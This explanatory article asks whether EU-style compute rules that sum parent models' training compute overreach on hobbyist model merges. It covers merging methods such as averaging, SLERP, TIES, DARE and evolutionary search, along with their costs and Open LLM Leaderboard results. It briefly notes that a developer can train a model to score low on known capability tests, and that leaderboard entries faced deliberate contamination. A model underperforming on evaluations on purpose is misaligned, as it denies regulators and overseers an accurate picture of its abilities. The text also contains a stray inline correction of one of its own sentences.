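# Do compute rules that add up the parents' training catch too many community model merges?

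## What is a summed-parent compute rule, and why would anyone want one?

Model merging makes a new AI model by combining the weights (the numbers inside) of existing ones, usually without further training. A summed-parent compute rule counts all the computation used to train the parent models toward the new model's total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain such a rule. When someone creates a model by merging or averaging weights, the compute used to produce those weights should be included in the new model's total. This total matters because several laws and proposals use training compute to determine which models they regulate. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, warned early on that merging could make training compute harder to determine.

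### Weights, training and merging

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. A computer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), then uses the weights to predict the next token through multiplication and addition. Training adjusts the weights to improve the predictions.

Developers usually train a language model in two stages, and Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a typical case. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, and picks up most of its general knowledge. The result is a base model. In post-training, the developer tunes it to follow instructions and to improve at particular skills such as coding. Anyone who has a base model's weights can train it further on a smaller amount of data, which produces a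 fine-tune. Meta released Llama 3's weights publicly, so people outside Meta can make fine-tunes too.

Now suppose that one person fine-tunes a base model on mathematics and another person fine-tunes the same base model on code. The two lists of weights have the same length and the same order, so they line up. The simplest merge is the average of the two:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_A + \theta_B)$$

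The merge just averages the parents' weights, so a weight that is 0.30 in the mathematics model and 0.50 in the code model becomes 0.40. Other methods count one parent more heavily or treat some weights differently, but they are also mostly arithmetic on files. The merged model is the same size as either parent and takes no more compute to run.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) attributes the success of merging mainly to the shared base model. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so each weight keeps roughly the role it had in the base. Models from separate pretraining runs don't have this correspondence, and a plain average of two of them typically performs terribly.

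### Counting training compute

Regulators and researchers count training compute in FLOP, single floating-point operations such as one addition or one multiplication. The Institute for Law & AI, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compares the count to the distance a car has travelled. (The speed of a chip, in operations per second, is a different quantity with a confusingly similar name.)

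For most language models a short formula gives a decent estimate:

$$C = 6 \times P \times D$$

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* and *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explain. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. Working out how each parameter should then change takes about twice as many, or 4.

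Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the smallest Llama 3:

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.79×10^25 FLOP, close to the 3.8×10^25 that Meta reports. The formula is still a heuristic. In "mixture-of-experts" models, for example, each token uses only some of the weights, so P should count only those. If a developer has published neither the model's size nor its token count, one can instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the fraction of that speed they reached in practice.

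A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP and presumes that a general-purpose model above it has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The 8-billion-parameter model is at about a fourteenth of that threshold, and the 405-billion-parameter model is at almost four times it. The thresholds proposed for international agreements vary more widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, lists strict thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, above which training would be prohibited.

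### Why regulators count compute at all

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value. It treats a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what someone can measure. Danger is what ought to attract scrutiny, and compute thresholds count operations because they can be measured, not because anyone thinks they are dangerous in themselves.

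The Institute for Law & AI's article sets out the general case for using training compute in rules. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and no developer can train a model without it. The measure doesn't depend on whose chips did the work. Developers estimate it before training starts because they have to budget for it, and an outsider can check it afterwards, for instance from the chip-hours a cloud company billed. Large training runs are also expensive. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put a run of 10^25 operations at roughly $7 million in hardware rental alone, so a threshold at that level should cover firms that can afford lawyers and safety testers, but not academics and individuals.

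*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives several reasons why testing what a model can do, the obvious alternative to a compute rule, is a poor first step in deciding whether to regulate it. The tests need a finished model, so a developer can't know in advance whether the law will apply. There is no agreed standard for them, and two competent evaluators may disagree. A developer can also train a model to score low on a known test, and failing to find a dangerous ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

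Training compute is only a rough guide to capability. The firmest evidence linking them is for scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls smoothly and predictably as training compute rises. Practical abilities improve less evenly. Smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored near zero on simple arithmetic, and performance rose well above chance at around 2×10^22 FLOP, though some researchers attribute such jumps to the way people score the tests. Heim and Koessler argue that compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is loose, and they conclude that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. Better algorithms weaken the relationship further, since developers need less compute each year for the same result. Improvements after pretraining also weaken it, and some are worth as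 much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Some small models, such as tools for designing molecules, may be dangerous at a tiny fraction of the compute.

These large concessions explain why supporters of compute thresholds claim so little for them. Heim and Koessler want compute to serve as an "initial filter". When a model crosses the threshold, its developer notifies the regulator, evaluates the model and assesses the risks. The results then determine which safeguards the developer needs, and unnecessary precautions can be dropped. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies extra scrutiny to online platforms with 45 million or more monthly users without assuming that reaching that number makes a platform harmful. Later papers take similar views. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose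 AI Models*, still treat cumulative compute as a proxy for capability, one that needs standard methods of measurement and regular updating. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts compute thresholds as a useful pre-screen but denies that they govern anything that happens after training.

One harmless merge above the compute threshold doesn't refute the rule, because the rule is a filter, and a filter is expected to stop some harmless models. A complaint about merges has to be that the rule stops too many harmless ones, or that getting through it is too burdensome.

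### The gap that summing closes

A developer who wants a powerful model but would rather stay under a 10^25 FLOP threshold could start by pretraining a base model with 4×10^24 FLOP. It could then make two copies and train each on different data for another 4×10^24 FLOP. Each copy would have used 8×10^24 FLOP in total, which is below the threshold. Finally, the developer could average the two copies' weights.

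If the rule counts only marginal compute, meaning the compute used by the merge itself and any training after it, the merged model's total is close to zero. The merge takes one addition and one halving for each weight, perhaps 10^12 operations for a very large model. The developer has used 1.2×10^25 FLOP on the model it meant to build from the start, without any single model crossing the threshold, a practice called split training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions the general worry under the name "structuring", a banking term for breaking up a large cash deposit so that every part stays below the reporting limit.

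One of the better arguments for compute thresholds, made by Heim and Koessler, is that they are hard to dodge, because a developer who cuts training compute also gets a weaker model. That would no longer hold if developers could split training across several models and merge them to recover the lost capability. A summed-parent rule makes the threshold hard to dodge again by counting the parents' training compute toward the merged model's total.

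Another reason to sum is that a fine-tune owes most of its ability to its base model, so counting only the fine-tuning compute would not be very informative. Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI models, already includes the compute used to train a pretrained base model when developers use it as a component of another model. Summing over the parents of a merge applies the same logic to several models instead of one.

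### The same sum, applied to a hobbyist

Anyone can download two fine-tunes of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and average them with free software. *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024) presents a toolkit that runs on ordinary processors with limited memory and that people have used for thousands of merges. The user writes a short recipe file that names the source models and the method, as *LLMTailor* (2026) explains, and the program works directly on the weight files. Merging small models takes minutes.

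By the 6PD formula, Meta spent about 6.3×10^24 FLOP on pretraining the 70-billion-parameter model. What the merge comes to depends on how one adds. The naive sum takes each parent's full history, and therefore counts Meta's pretraining run twice. The distinct compute counts every training run in the ancestry once. (The fine-tuning itself hardly matters here. Heim and Koessler put it at around 1% of pretraining compute in the usual case.)

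| How the rule counts | Hobbyist merging two 70B fine-tunes | Developer merging two split pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal compute | about 10^11 FLOP | about 10^12 FLOP |
| Distinct compute | 6.3×10^24 FLOP | 1.2×10^25 FLOP |
| Naive sum | 1.26×10^25 FLOP | 1.6×10^25 FLOP |

With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the marginal count catches neither of them and the naive sum catches both. The distinct count catches only one, but that doesn't tell us much because the numbers are arbitrary.

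*The last sentence above should read, "The distinct count separates them, but that depends a good deal on the numbers in the example."* A hobbyist who merged models from two separate pretraining runs of that size would also reach 1.26×10^25 FLOP on the distinct count.

Lower thresholds also cover merges of smaller models. Two fine-tunes of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 have a naive sum of 1.44×10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the lowest strict threshold in *How to Catch a GPU*. The proposal that sets this threshold would also require licensing or monitoring above 10^22 FLOP, so each parent would already be supervised. If the proposal used the naive sum, averaging the two models would be prohibited rather than supervised.

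Summing also weakens the case for counting compute. A high count was supposed to identify a rich developer, but the hobbyist has spent almost nothing. Meta paid for the run, and the hobbyist has no records of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing threshold rules rely on self-reported figures with no independent technical check, and someone who merges downloaded models can only pass on the figures others reported, if any. Heim and Koessler saw a related problem with fine-tunes and recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because a fresh count for every fine-tuned version would burden developers and greatly increase the number of people under regulation.

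### Overbreadth and its opposite

A rule is overbroad to the extent that it covers cases outside its purpose, and underinclusive to the extent that it misses cases within it. A compute threshold is meant to find models that may be capable enough to cause large-scale harm. A summed-parent rule is therefore overbroad when it covers a harmless average of two public models, and a marginal-compute rule is underinclusive when it misses training that has been split up. Raising the threshold makes a rule less overbroad but more underinclusive, and lowering it does the opposite.

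A model made on a hobbyist's small budget can still be dangerous, so the budget doesn't settle whether the rule is too broad. That depends on whether the merge can do something worrying that its parents could not. The arguments for and against summing both depend on how much capability merging adds. If it adds little, the hobbyist's model deserves no extra scrutiny, but split training is also a poor way to evade the law, so there is less of a gap to close. If it adds a lot, the gap is real, but some hobbyists' merges also deserve a look. One rule can spare the hobbyist and still catch the developer only if pieces trained to be merged combine much better than whatever files a hobbyist finds online, or if the rule can use some other difference between the two cases, such as who paid for the parents.

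## How is a merge made, and what does it cost?

Most merges repeat one short calculation for every weight in the model. The methods differ mainly in how they handle conflicts between the parents' weights. Few need more arithmetic than the merged model will use to generate a sentence.

### Averaging and spherical interpolation

Linear averaging takes any number of parents and gives each one a share. If $\theta_i$ is the list of weights of parent $i$ and $w_i$ is its share, then

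$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

When each parent gets an equal share, the merge is a plain average of the parents. The documentation for *mergekit*, Arcee AI's free merging toolkit, lists linear averaging as a method for similar checkpoints (snapshots of a model during training) and for "model soups", which average several fine-tunes of one base model.

Averaging works less reliably as the parents drift apart. Song and Zheng give a bound on the damage in terms of loss, the model's prediction error:

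$$\text{loss}(\theta_{\text{avg}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{loss}(\theta_A) + \text{loss}(\theta_B)\big) \le \tfrac{L}{8}\,\lVert \theta_A - \theta_B \rVert^2$$

The left side is how much worse the merged model does than its parents do on average. The right side is the squared distance between the parents' weights, multiplied by a constant L that measures how sharply the loss can curve. If two fine-tunes are twice as far apart, the worst case is four times as bad. This is only a ceiling, and many merges do much better.

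Spherical interpolation, or SLERP, treats each parent's weights as an arrow in a space with one dimension per weight. The plain average of two arrows that point in different directions is shorter than either. Two arrows of length 1 at a right angle, for example, average to an arrow of length 0.71. SLERP moves along the arc between them instead, so its midpoint still has length 1:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\sin((1-t)\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_A + \frac{\sin(t\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_B$$

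Ω is the angle between the arrows, and t sets how far along the arc the merge lies, from 0 at the first parent to 1 at the second. SLERP takes only two parents, so a hobbyist with three has to merge two of them and then merge the result with the third.

*Arcee's MergeKit* credits SLERP's success to the loss often being lower along the arc than along the straight line. But the angle between two fine-tunes of one base is usually small, so the two formulas give nearly the same result. The paper's own test fits this. It merged the chat version of Llama 2 7B with Meditron-7B, a medical model from the same base, and the two methods' scores were so close that the gaps could easily be noise. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the average scored 39.1% and SLERP 39.2%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they scored 48.4% and 48.0%.

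### Adding up the differences from the base

An average dilutes what each parent learned. If only the mathematics fine-tune changed a certain weight, a half-and-half merge keeps half of the change. Task arithmetic avoids this by working with the changes themselves. It subtracts the base model from each fine-tune, which gives a "task vector" $\tau_i$, and then adds the task vectors back to the base $\theta_0$:

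$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_i \tau_i$$

The user picks the scale λ. With two parents, λ = ½ gives the plain average, and λ = 1 keeps each change at full size. People use the method to combine several skills in one model.

Here is an example with models of four weights each. It also includes TIES, a refinement of task arithmetic.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
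|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics fine-tune | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Code fine-tune | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics minus base | +0.20 | 0 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Code minus base | 0 | −0.20 | +0.04 | −0.06 |
| Average | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.095 | 0.82 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| TIES, λ = 1 | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

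For weight 1, averaging gives (0.70 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.60, which loses half of the change from mathematics training. Task arithmetic gives 0.50 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.70, which keeps all of it. Mathematics training raised weight 4 and code training lowered it, so task arithmetic gives 0.80 + 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.84, which suits neither parent. Researchers call this conflict interference, and it gets worse with more parents.

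TIES (short for "trim, elect sign and merge") deals with interference in three steps. First it trims each task vector to its largest changes. If the user asks it to keep half, the mathematics vector keeps +0.20 and +0.10, and the code vector keeps −0.20 and −0.06. Next it elects a sign for each weight by adding up the surviving changes. For weight 4 the total is +0.04, so the sign is positive. Finally it averages only the changes that agree with the elected sign, and adds the result to the base. The code model's −0.06 drops out, and weight 4 becomes 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90. Eliasof (2026), in *CrossMean*, expresses TIES with a mask $m_i$ that is 1 where parent $i$'s change survives and 0 where it doesn't. For each single weight this amounts to

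$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i m_i\,\tau_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

with no change to the base where every mask is 0.

DARE ("drop and rescale") randomly drops each change that fine-tuning made to the weights with probability p. It multiplies the remaining changes by 1/(1−p) so that the expected change stays the same. With p = 0.9, about nine in ten changes are dropped and the rest become ten times as large. This would be risky with only four weights, but over billions of them the errors tend to cancel. TianPan.co's *Model Merging in Production* (2026), a developer's blog post, reports that fine-tunes keep their performance even after losing 90–99% of their changes. Users can combine DARE with the sign election from TIES.

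More elaborate methods don't always produce better merges. In the medical test in *Arcee's MergeKit*, the merge that combined DARE and TIES came last of the four merges on all six benchmarks and did worse than the unmerged chat model on the three general ones. One likely reason is that Meditron had long extra pretraining on medical text, so fewer of its changes were redundant. The test also had only two parents and doesn't show how other settings would have done.

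With more parents, resolving conflicts seems to help. In *RegMean++*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2025) merged eight small image classifiers, each fine-tuned for a different task. Mean accuracy was 66.3% with averaging, 67.5% with task arithmetic and 71.9% with TIES, which resolves conflicts between parents. All three were well below the 90.3% average of the eight separate models.

### Stacking layers and assembling experts

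A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Instead of blending weights, a hobbyist can copy whole layers into a taller stack:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (A_1, \dots, A_{24},\; B_9, \dots, B_{32})$$

Stacking can combine the first 24 layers of model A with the last 24 of model B to make a model with 48 layers. A and B can be the same model, in which case the merge has only one parent. Hobbyists call stacked models frankenmerges. Goliath-120b is a popular one, and the developers of SOLAR-10.7B used stacking as a first step in building it. A stacked model is larger than its parents, so it takes more memory and compute to run.

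A hobbyist can also assemble a mixture-of-experts model from existing ones. Such a model holds several alternative versions of some of its layers, called experts, and a small router chooses among them for each token. If $x$ is what arrives at the layer, $E_i$ is expert $i$ and $g_i$ is the importance the router gives it, the output is

$$y = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{chosen}} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

In a mixture-of-experts merge, the experts come from the parents and the other layers from one base model. The router is the only new part. In mergekit, the user can write a few sample prompts for each expert, and the program sets the router from the model's internal response to them. The router can also start with random settings, but it then needs further training. LogoS-7Bx2-MoE-13B, for example, combines two 7-billion-parameter models but has only about 13 billion parameters, because the experts share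 the remaining layers.

### Which merges need a common base?

Averaging, SLERP, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE need parents with a common base. Stacking and expert assembly can combine parents without a common base because they copy whole blocks instead of blending individual weights. However, blocks from unrelated models rarely work together without further training.

Some methods avoid the need for a common base. Models from separate pretraining runs don't average well, partly because the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. The fifth unit in one model may serve the same function as the nine-hundredth in another. As Song and Zheng explain, a layer with n units has n! possible orders that give the same output. Methods such as Git Re-Basin search for the order that best matches the two models, then average them. *Arcee's MergeKit* calls this line of work promising but much less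 widely adopted, and its January 2025 version still lists Git Re-Basin as a planned addition. If these methods became good enough for large language models, hobbyists could combine separate pretraining runs, and even the distinct compute of a merge would grow with every parent.

### How mergekit works

This mergekit recipe, run with a single command, would carry out the task-arithmetic merge from the example (the model names are made up):

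```
merge_method: task_arithmetic
base_model: example/base-8b
models:
  - model: example/mathematics-8b
    parameters:
      weight: 1.0
  - model: example/code-8b
    parameters:
      weight: 1.0
parameters:
  normalize: false
dtype: bfloat16
```

The last line sets the number format. Recipes can also give different layers different shares, or list ranges of layers for stacking. People often choose the numbers by trial and error. A sample recipe by the Merge Crew, a hobby group on Hugging Face (the main site for sharing models), gives a Norwegian fine-tune a weight of 0.6 and keeps 53% of its changes.

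An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 GB at two bytes per weight, so two parents and their base come to 48 GB, more than most home computers can hold in memory. The program therefore merges the models one tensor (one table of weights) at a time. It reads the matching tensors from each file, combines them and writes the result. The largest tensor in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 is only about 1 GB, so the merge can run on an ordinary processor, and 8 GB of graphics memory is enough to speed it up.

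The program also drafts a model card, the page that describes a model on Hugging Face, with some basic information about the merge. The user can post the draft, extend it or rewrite it. The recipe lists every direct parent, which would help anyone who has to add up their compute, but it doesn't list the grandparents, and merges often have them. One mergekit command runs several merges in a row, each using the results of earlier ones, so a model made in an afternoon can have several generations of ancestors.

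Charles Goddard wrote mergekit, whose public repository dates from August 2023, and Arcee AI acquired it about half a year later. It was under the LGPL, a standard open-source licence, until February 2025, when *Meet MergeKit v0.1* (Goddard and Atkins, 2025) announced a move to the Business Source License. Arcee asked large companies and very successful start-ups to negotiate a commercial licence, while hobbyists could carry on as before. On 31 October 2025 the company went back to the LGPL. *Mergekit Returns To Its Roots* (Atkins, 2025) explained that the custom licence had put off people it didn't restrict: "Even when the answer is 'you're fine,' the question itself slows adoption." A compute rule with unclear scope could likewise put off hobbyists it never applied to.

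People still maintain and use the toolkit in 2026, though interest seems to have cooled. In late October 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a listing of software statistics, showed 7,418 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) and a new version, 0.1.5, released days earlier. Over the previous year, 15 people contributed 32 changes to the code, and users opened only 9 of the project's 316 all-time issues (bug reports and questions). These figures don't measure how many merges people made, and the listing has no download numbers.

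### What one merge costs

The formulas give a rough count of the operations per weight. A plain average takes one addition and one halving. Task arithmetic with a separate scale for each parent takes two subtractions, two multiplications and two additions. SLERP takes about nine operations because it must first compute the angle. For TIES, which must find the largest changes and compare signs, 10 to 20 is a fair guess.

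| Step | Operations per weight | Total for 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking layers | 0 | 0 |
| Plain average | 2 | 1.6×10^10 |
| Task arithmetic | 6 | 4.8×10^10 |
| SLERP | about 9 | 7×10^10 |
| TIES | 10 to 20 | about 10^11 |
| Pretraining one parent | 6 per token, for 15 trillion tokens | 7.2×10^23 |

A plain average of two 8-billion-parameter models takes as much compute as generating one token of text, and task arithmetic takes as much as training on one token. Pretraining one parent on 15 trillion tokens therefore took 15 trillion times as much compute as the task-arithmetic merge.

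A merge takes so little arithmetic that most of the time goes into reading and writing files. *Model Merging on GPU Cloud with TIES, DARE, SLERP and Evolutionary Merging*, a blog post by Spheron, a company that rents out graphics processors (GPUs), puts a TIES merge of 70-billion-parameter models at 45 minutes and about $1.51 on one Nvidia H100 in April 2026. An H100 can perform more than 10^18 operations in that time, but the merge needs only about 10^12. An outsider who estimated the compute from chip-hours, as one would for a training run, could overstate it a millionfold unless they allowed for how idle the chip was.

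### Methods that need data or a search

Some methods cost more because they look at how the parents behave before choosing the shares. RegMean, short for regression mean, needs calibration data, a small set of example inputs for each parent's task. The user runs these through each parent and records what arrives at every layer. RegMean then solves for the merged weights that best reproduce the outputs of all the parents' layers:

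$$W_{\text{merged}} = \Big(\sum_i G_i\Big)^{-1} \sum_i G_i W_i, \qquad G_i = X_i^{\top} X_i$$

$W_i$ holds parent i's weights in that layer and $X_i$ the inputs the layer received. For a layer with a single input, $G_i$ is one number, the sum of the squared inputs, and the formula becomes a weighted average. If this number is 9 for the mathematics model and 1 for the code model, and their weights are 0.30 and 0.50, the merged weight is (9 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.50) / 10 = 0.32. This is close to the weight of the mathematics model, which uses that input more. Fisher merging also needs data, but it counts each parent's weight in proportion to an estimate of how much that parent's predictions depend on it.

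Assuming half a million tokens of calibration text per parent, which is not a low figure, running two 8-billion-parameter models over it takes about 1.6×10^16 operations, several hundred thousand times as many as the task-arithmetic merge. The extra computation can improve accuracy. In the test with eight image classifiers, Nguyen and colleagues measured 71.9% for TIES, 82.4% for RegMean, and 84.4% for their own variant of RegMean, which accounts for how merged early layers alter the inputs of later ones. However, TSV-M, a newer method that uses no data, reached 83.1%.

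Evolutionary merging takes even more compute because it searches over recipes. The Japanese company Sakana AI presented it in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024). The search starts with a set of recipes that differ in their shares and other settings. The program builds each merge, tests it on a set of questions and keeps the recipes with the best scores. It then mixes and slightly alters these to make the next set, and repeats. Sakana's version can also search over the order in which text passes through the parents' layers.

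The main Sakana example is EvoLLM-JP, which combines a Japanese language model with mathematics models, all built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral base. *MERGE3* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025) compared it with simpler merges on grade-school mathematics problems in Japanese, where an answer counted only if it was correct and in Japanese. The best parent solved 24%, task arithmetic and a TIES–DARE merge without a search solved 8% each, and EvoLLM-JP solved 49%. A good recipe can evidently matter more than the choice of method, at least on a task that needs two skills at once.

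A search against test questions might only teach the model the format of the test. Mencattini and colleagues checked for this by merging an Italian model with itself, using their version of the search. Its score on Italian mathematics problems fell from 32% to 23%, which suggests that adapting to the format doesn't explain the gains. But the genuine merge in Italian reached 34%, only slightly better than the unmerged model.

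Testing uses nearly all of the compute in a search. Mencattini and colleagues estimate that the tests for Sakana's search, which tried 1,000 merges on about 1,000 questions each, took 4×10^18 FLOP, and that the search would take 62 days on one RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card. Their smaller version tries 175 merges on 20 to 100 questions and predicts the remaining answers statistically. It needs about a fiftieth of the compute, finishes in 10 to 21 hours, and scores 34% to 42% on the Japanese problems. Hobbyists can run such searches with mergekit. According to Arcee AI's *How to get started with Evolutionary Model Merging*, one GPU with 24 GB of memory is enough for models of about 7 billion parameters. Spheron estimates that a search of 100 merges on four rented H100s costs about $24.

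The full Sakana search used roughly 80 million times as many operations as a task-arithmetic merge of two 8-billion-parameter models, but less than a hundred-thousandth as many as Meta used to pretrain the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Even a rule that counted every test hobbyists ran would therefore count very little compute.

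## How many merged models are there, and how good were the leaderboard winners?

Hobbyists have made thousands of merged language models, possibly tens of thousands, but a firm count is hard to find. Merges are a small minority of the models on Hugging Face, but they were more prominent on the site's best-known ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, where they often came near the top. Those scores are poor evidence that merging makes models much more capable.

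### Counting merges

Hugging Face had 2.96 million public models in August 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's mid-year report. That total includes language, image, speech and other models. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026), published earlier that year, mentions merging as one of the ways people build on existing models but gives no separate figure for it.

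The best evidence on how common merges are comes from *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), in which Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg traced parents and children among 1.86 million models on the site. They found merges "considerably more rare" than the other kinds of derivative, which are fine-tunes, adapters (small sets of extra weights) and quantizations (compressed copies). Even 100,000 merges would be only about 3% of today's models. The share among language models must be higher, since people mostly merge those, but it can't be calculated from these figures.

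Merged models are hard to count partly because of incomplete labelling. Laufer and colleagues could trace only the relationships that uploaders had recorded, and about a third of the models had no model card. Even counts of ordinary derivatives disagree. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's claim that people had made more than 300,000 derivatives of its Qwen models. The AI Wire reports that Hugging Face counted 151,448 that month.

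One Hugging Face user's collection, titled "Merges", has 1,292 items. Many merges probably involved little thought. One model's description reads "Merge of top 7B models with SLERP method".

People can also make merges on a website that runs mergekit for them, and many of the results go to a shared account, Hugging Face's *mergekit community*. A typical upload is Hugging Face's *mergekit-slerp-eundxnq*, whose name gives the tool, the method and seven apparently random letters. It has 16.1 GB of files, about the size expected for an 8-billion-parameter model, with a 433-byte recipe and a model card of about one kilobyte. The only listed contributor is MergeKitBot, the program that uploaded it. A regulator could find the parents in the recipe but would need another source to learn who ordered the merge.

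Long ancestries also make it harder to add up compute. Laufer and colleagues found some lines of descent nearly 40 generations long. They suggest that if merging becomes more popular, it could join almost all the separate family trees on the site into one.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

The Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models with public weights by their average score on a set of automatic tests. Klu, a software company, says in its glossary entry *Model merging* that the leaderboard ran from 2023 until Hugging Face retired it in 2025, and that merges regularly held top positions. Song and Zheng also report that merged models reached the top ranks.

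Merges were probably more common on the leaderboard than on the site as a whole, because the leaderboard covered only language models that people had chosen to submit. A merge takes minutes to make and a high rank brought attention, so people who liked merging had good reason to submit many.

This annoyed some of the people who did the training. Around December 2023, the user ajibawa-2023 complained in *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models* that people put great effort into a full fine-tune, only for someone else to merge it with other models and take the top places. Another user, Phil337, wrote that some contributors released new versions within days of each other to gain a fraction of a point, "even if it means deliberate contamination". Contamination means that a model's training data includes test questions. Phil337 also doubted that a merge of 7-billion-parameter Mistral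 models could deserve to rank above every 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

The same user was still glad that merges existed, and argued that combining two good fine-tunes with different blind spots gives a better model overall. Others pointed out that the boundary between merges and fine-tunes was blurred, because some people fine-tuned their merges and others fine-tuned somebody else's fine-tune.

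Hugging Face's staff decided against a separate leaderboard for merges because some were high quality. A staff member created a "merge" tag and started adding it to models, and the leaderboard then showed visitors which models had it. The staff acknowledged that tagging relied on uploaders' good faith. As the thread closed, Phil337 predicted that a voluntary tag without a filter would make no real difference.

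A second version of the leaderboard, which was taking submissions by June 2024, had different tests and better labels. In a November 2024 copy of the results Hugging Face published, merges had their own category, "base merges and moerges" (moerges are mixture-of-experts merges). Another column marked whether each model was merged, so that readers could leave the merges out. But the entry for a merge's base model just repeated the merge's own name, so readers couldn't use it to identify the parents.

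The six tests covered following instructions, mixed reasoning, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, puzzles set in long stories, and a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Where a model could score by guessing, the leaderboard rescaled the result so that guessing earned nothing:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{raw accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

The science questions, for example, had four possible answers, so random guessing would get 25% right. A model that got 35.6% right scored (0.356 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 14 points.

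Here are some of the entries from November 2024:

| Model | Kind | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+, August 2024 version | Chat model | 103 billion | 33.6 |
| YiSM-blossom5.1-34B-SLERP | Merge | 34 billion | 31.4 |
| Command R+, original version | Chat model | 103 billion | 31.0 |
| Rombos-Qwen2.5-7B-Inst-BaseMerge-TIES | Merge | 7 billion | 27.1 |
| Command R | Chat model | 34 billion | 25.3 |
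| Book-Gut12B | Merge | 12 billion | 23.3 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | Chat model | 8 billion | 22.1 |
| Evolutionstory-7B-v2.2 | Merge | 7 billion | 20.8 |

The highest average on the whole board was 51.2, far above the scores of these small merges. The two 7-billion-parameter merges scored quite differently, most likely because one came from the newer Qwen2.5 models and the other from Mistral. The Qwen merge's average of 27.1 may understate its ability, because it includes a score of exactly zero in mathematics. The much larger Command R also scored zero there, so the zeros look more like a problem with the format of the answers than a complete inability to do the problems.

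RYS-XLarge, a leader from 2024, may not have combined different models. Its maker reportedly took one 72-billion-parameter model and repeated some of its layers. If so, any real gain must have come from the extra computation per token when the model ran, not from pooling the skills of several parents.

### Merging the top 20 at random

Automerger, a program built by the language model developer Maxime Labonne, produced merges that nobody designed. It picked two models at random from the leaderboard's top 20 and merged them, using SLERP with a probability of 40% and the combination of DARE and TIES with a probability of 60%. It used the same settings each time.

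In *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*, the blogger kosti collected the scores of 110 of these merges on four benchmarks. GPT4All combines common-sense and reading tests, AGIEval uses mathematics problems and law exams, BigBench covers a wide variety of tasks, and TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

The base models that automerger used most often give an idea of what the top 20 looked like. StrangeMerges_32-7B-slerp was the base in 14 of the 110 merges, and its name suggests that it was already a SLERP merge and one of a long series. Experiment26-7B was the base in 10, and rwitz/experiment26-truthy-iter-0, whose name suggests that it descends from Experiment26, was the base in 9. Many of the leaders were probably close relatives, and merging close relatives leaves little to combine.

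On GPT4All, AGIEval and BigBench, the scores were spread roughly evenly around the middle. On TruthfulQA they had a long tail, and merges that did well on it tended to do worse on the other tests, especially GPT4All. BigBench scores barely correlated with the others. If some of these merges had been much more capable than the rest, they should have done better on all four tests. Their differences look more like noise and trade-offs, although correlations should also be weaker among models this similar.

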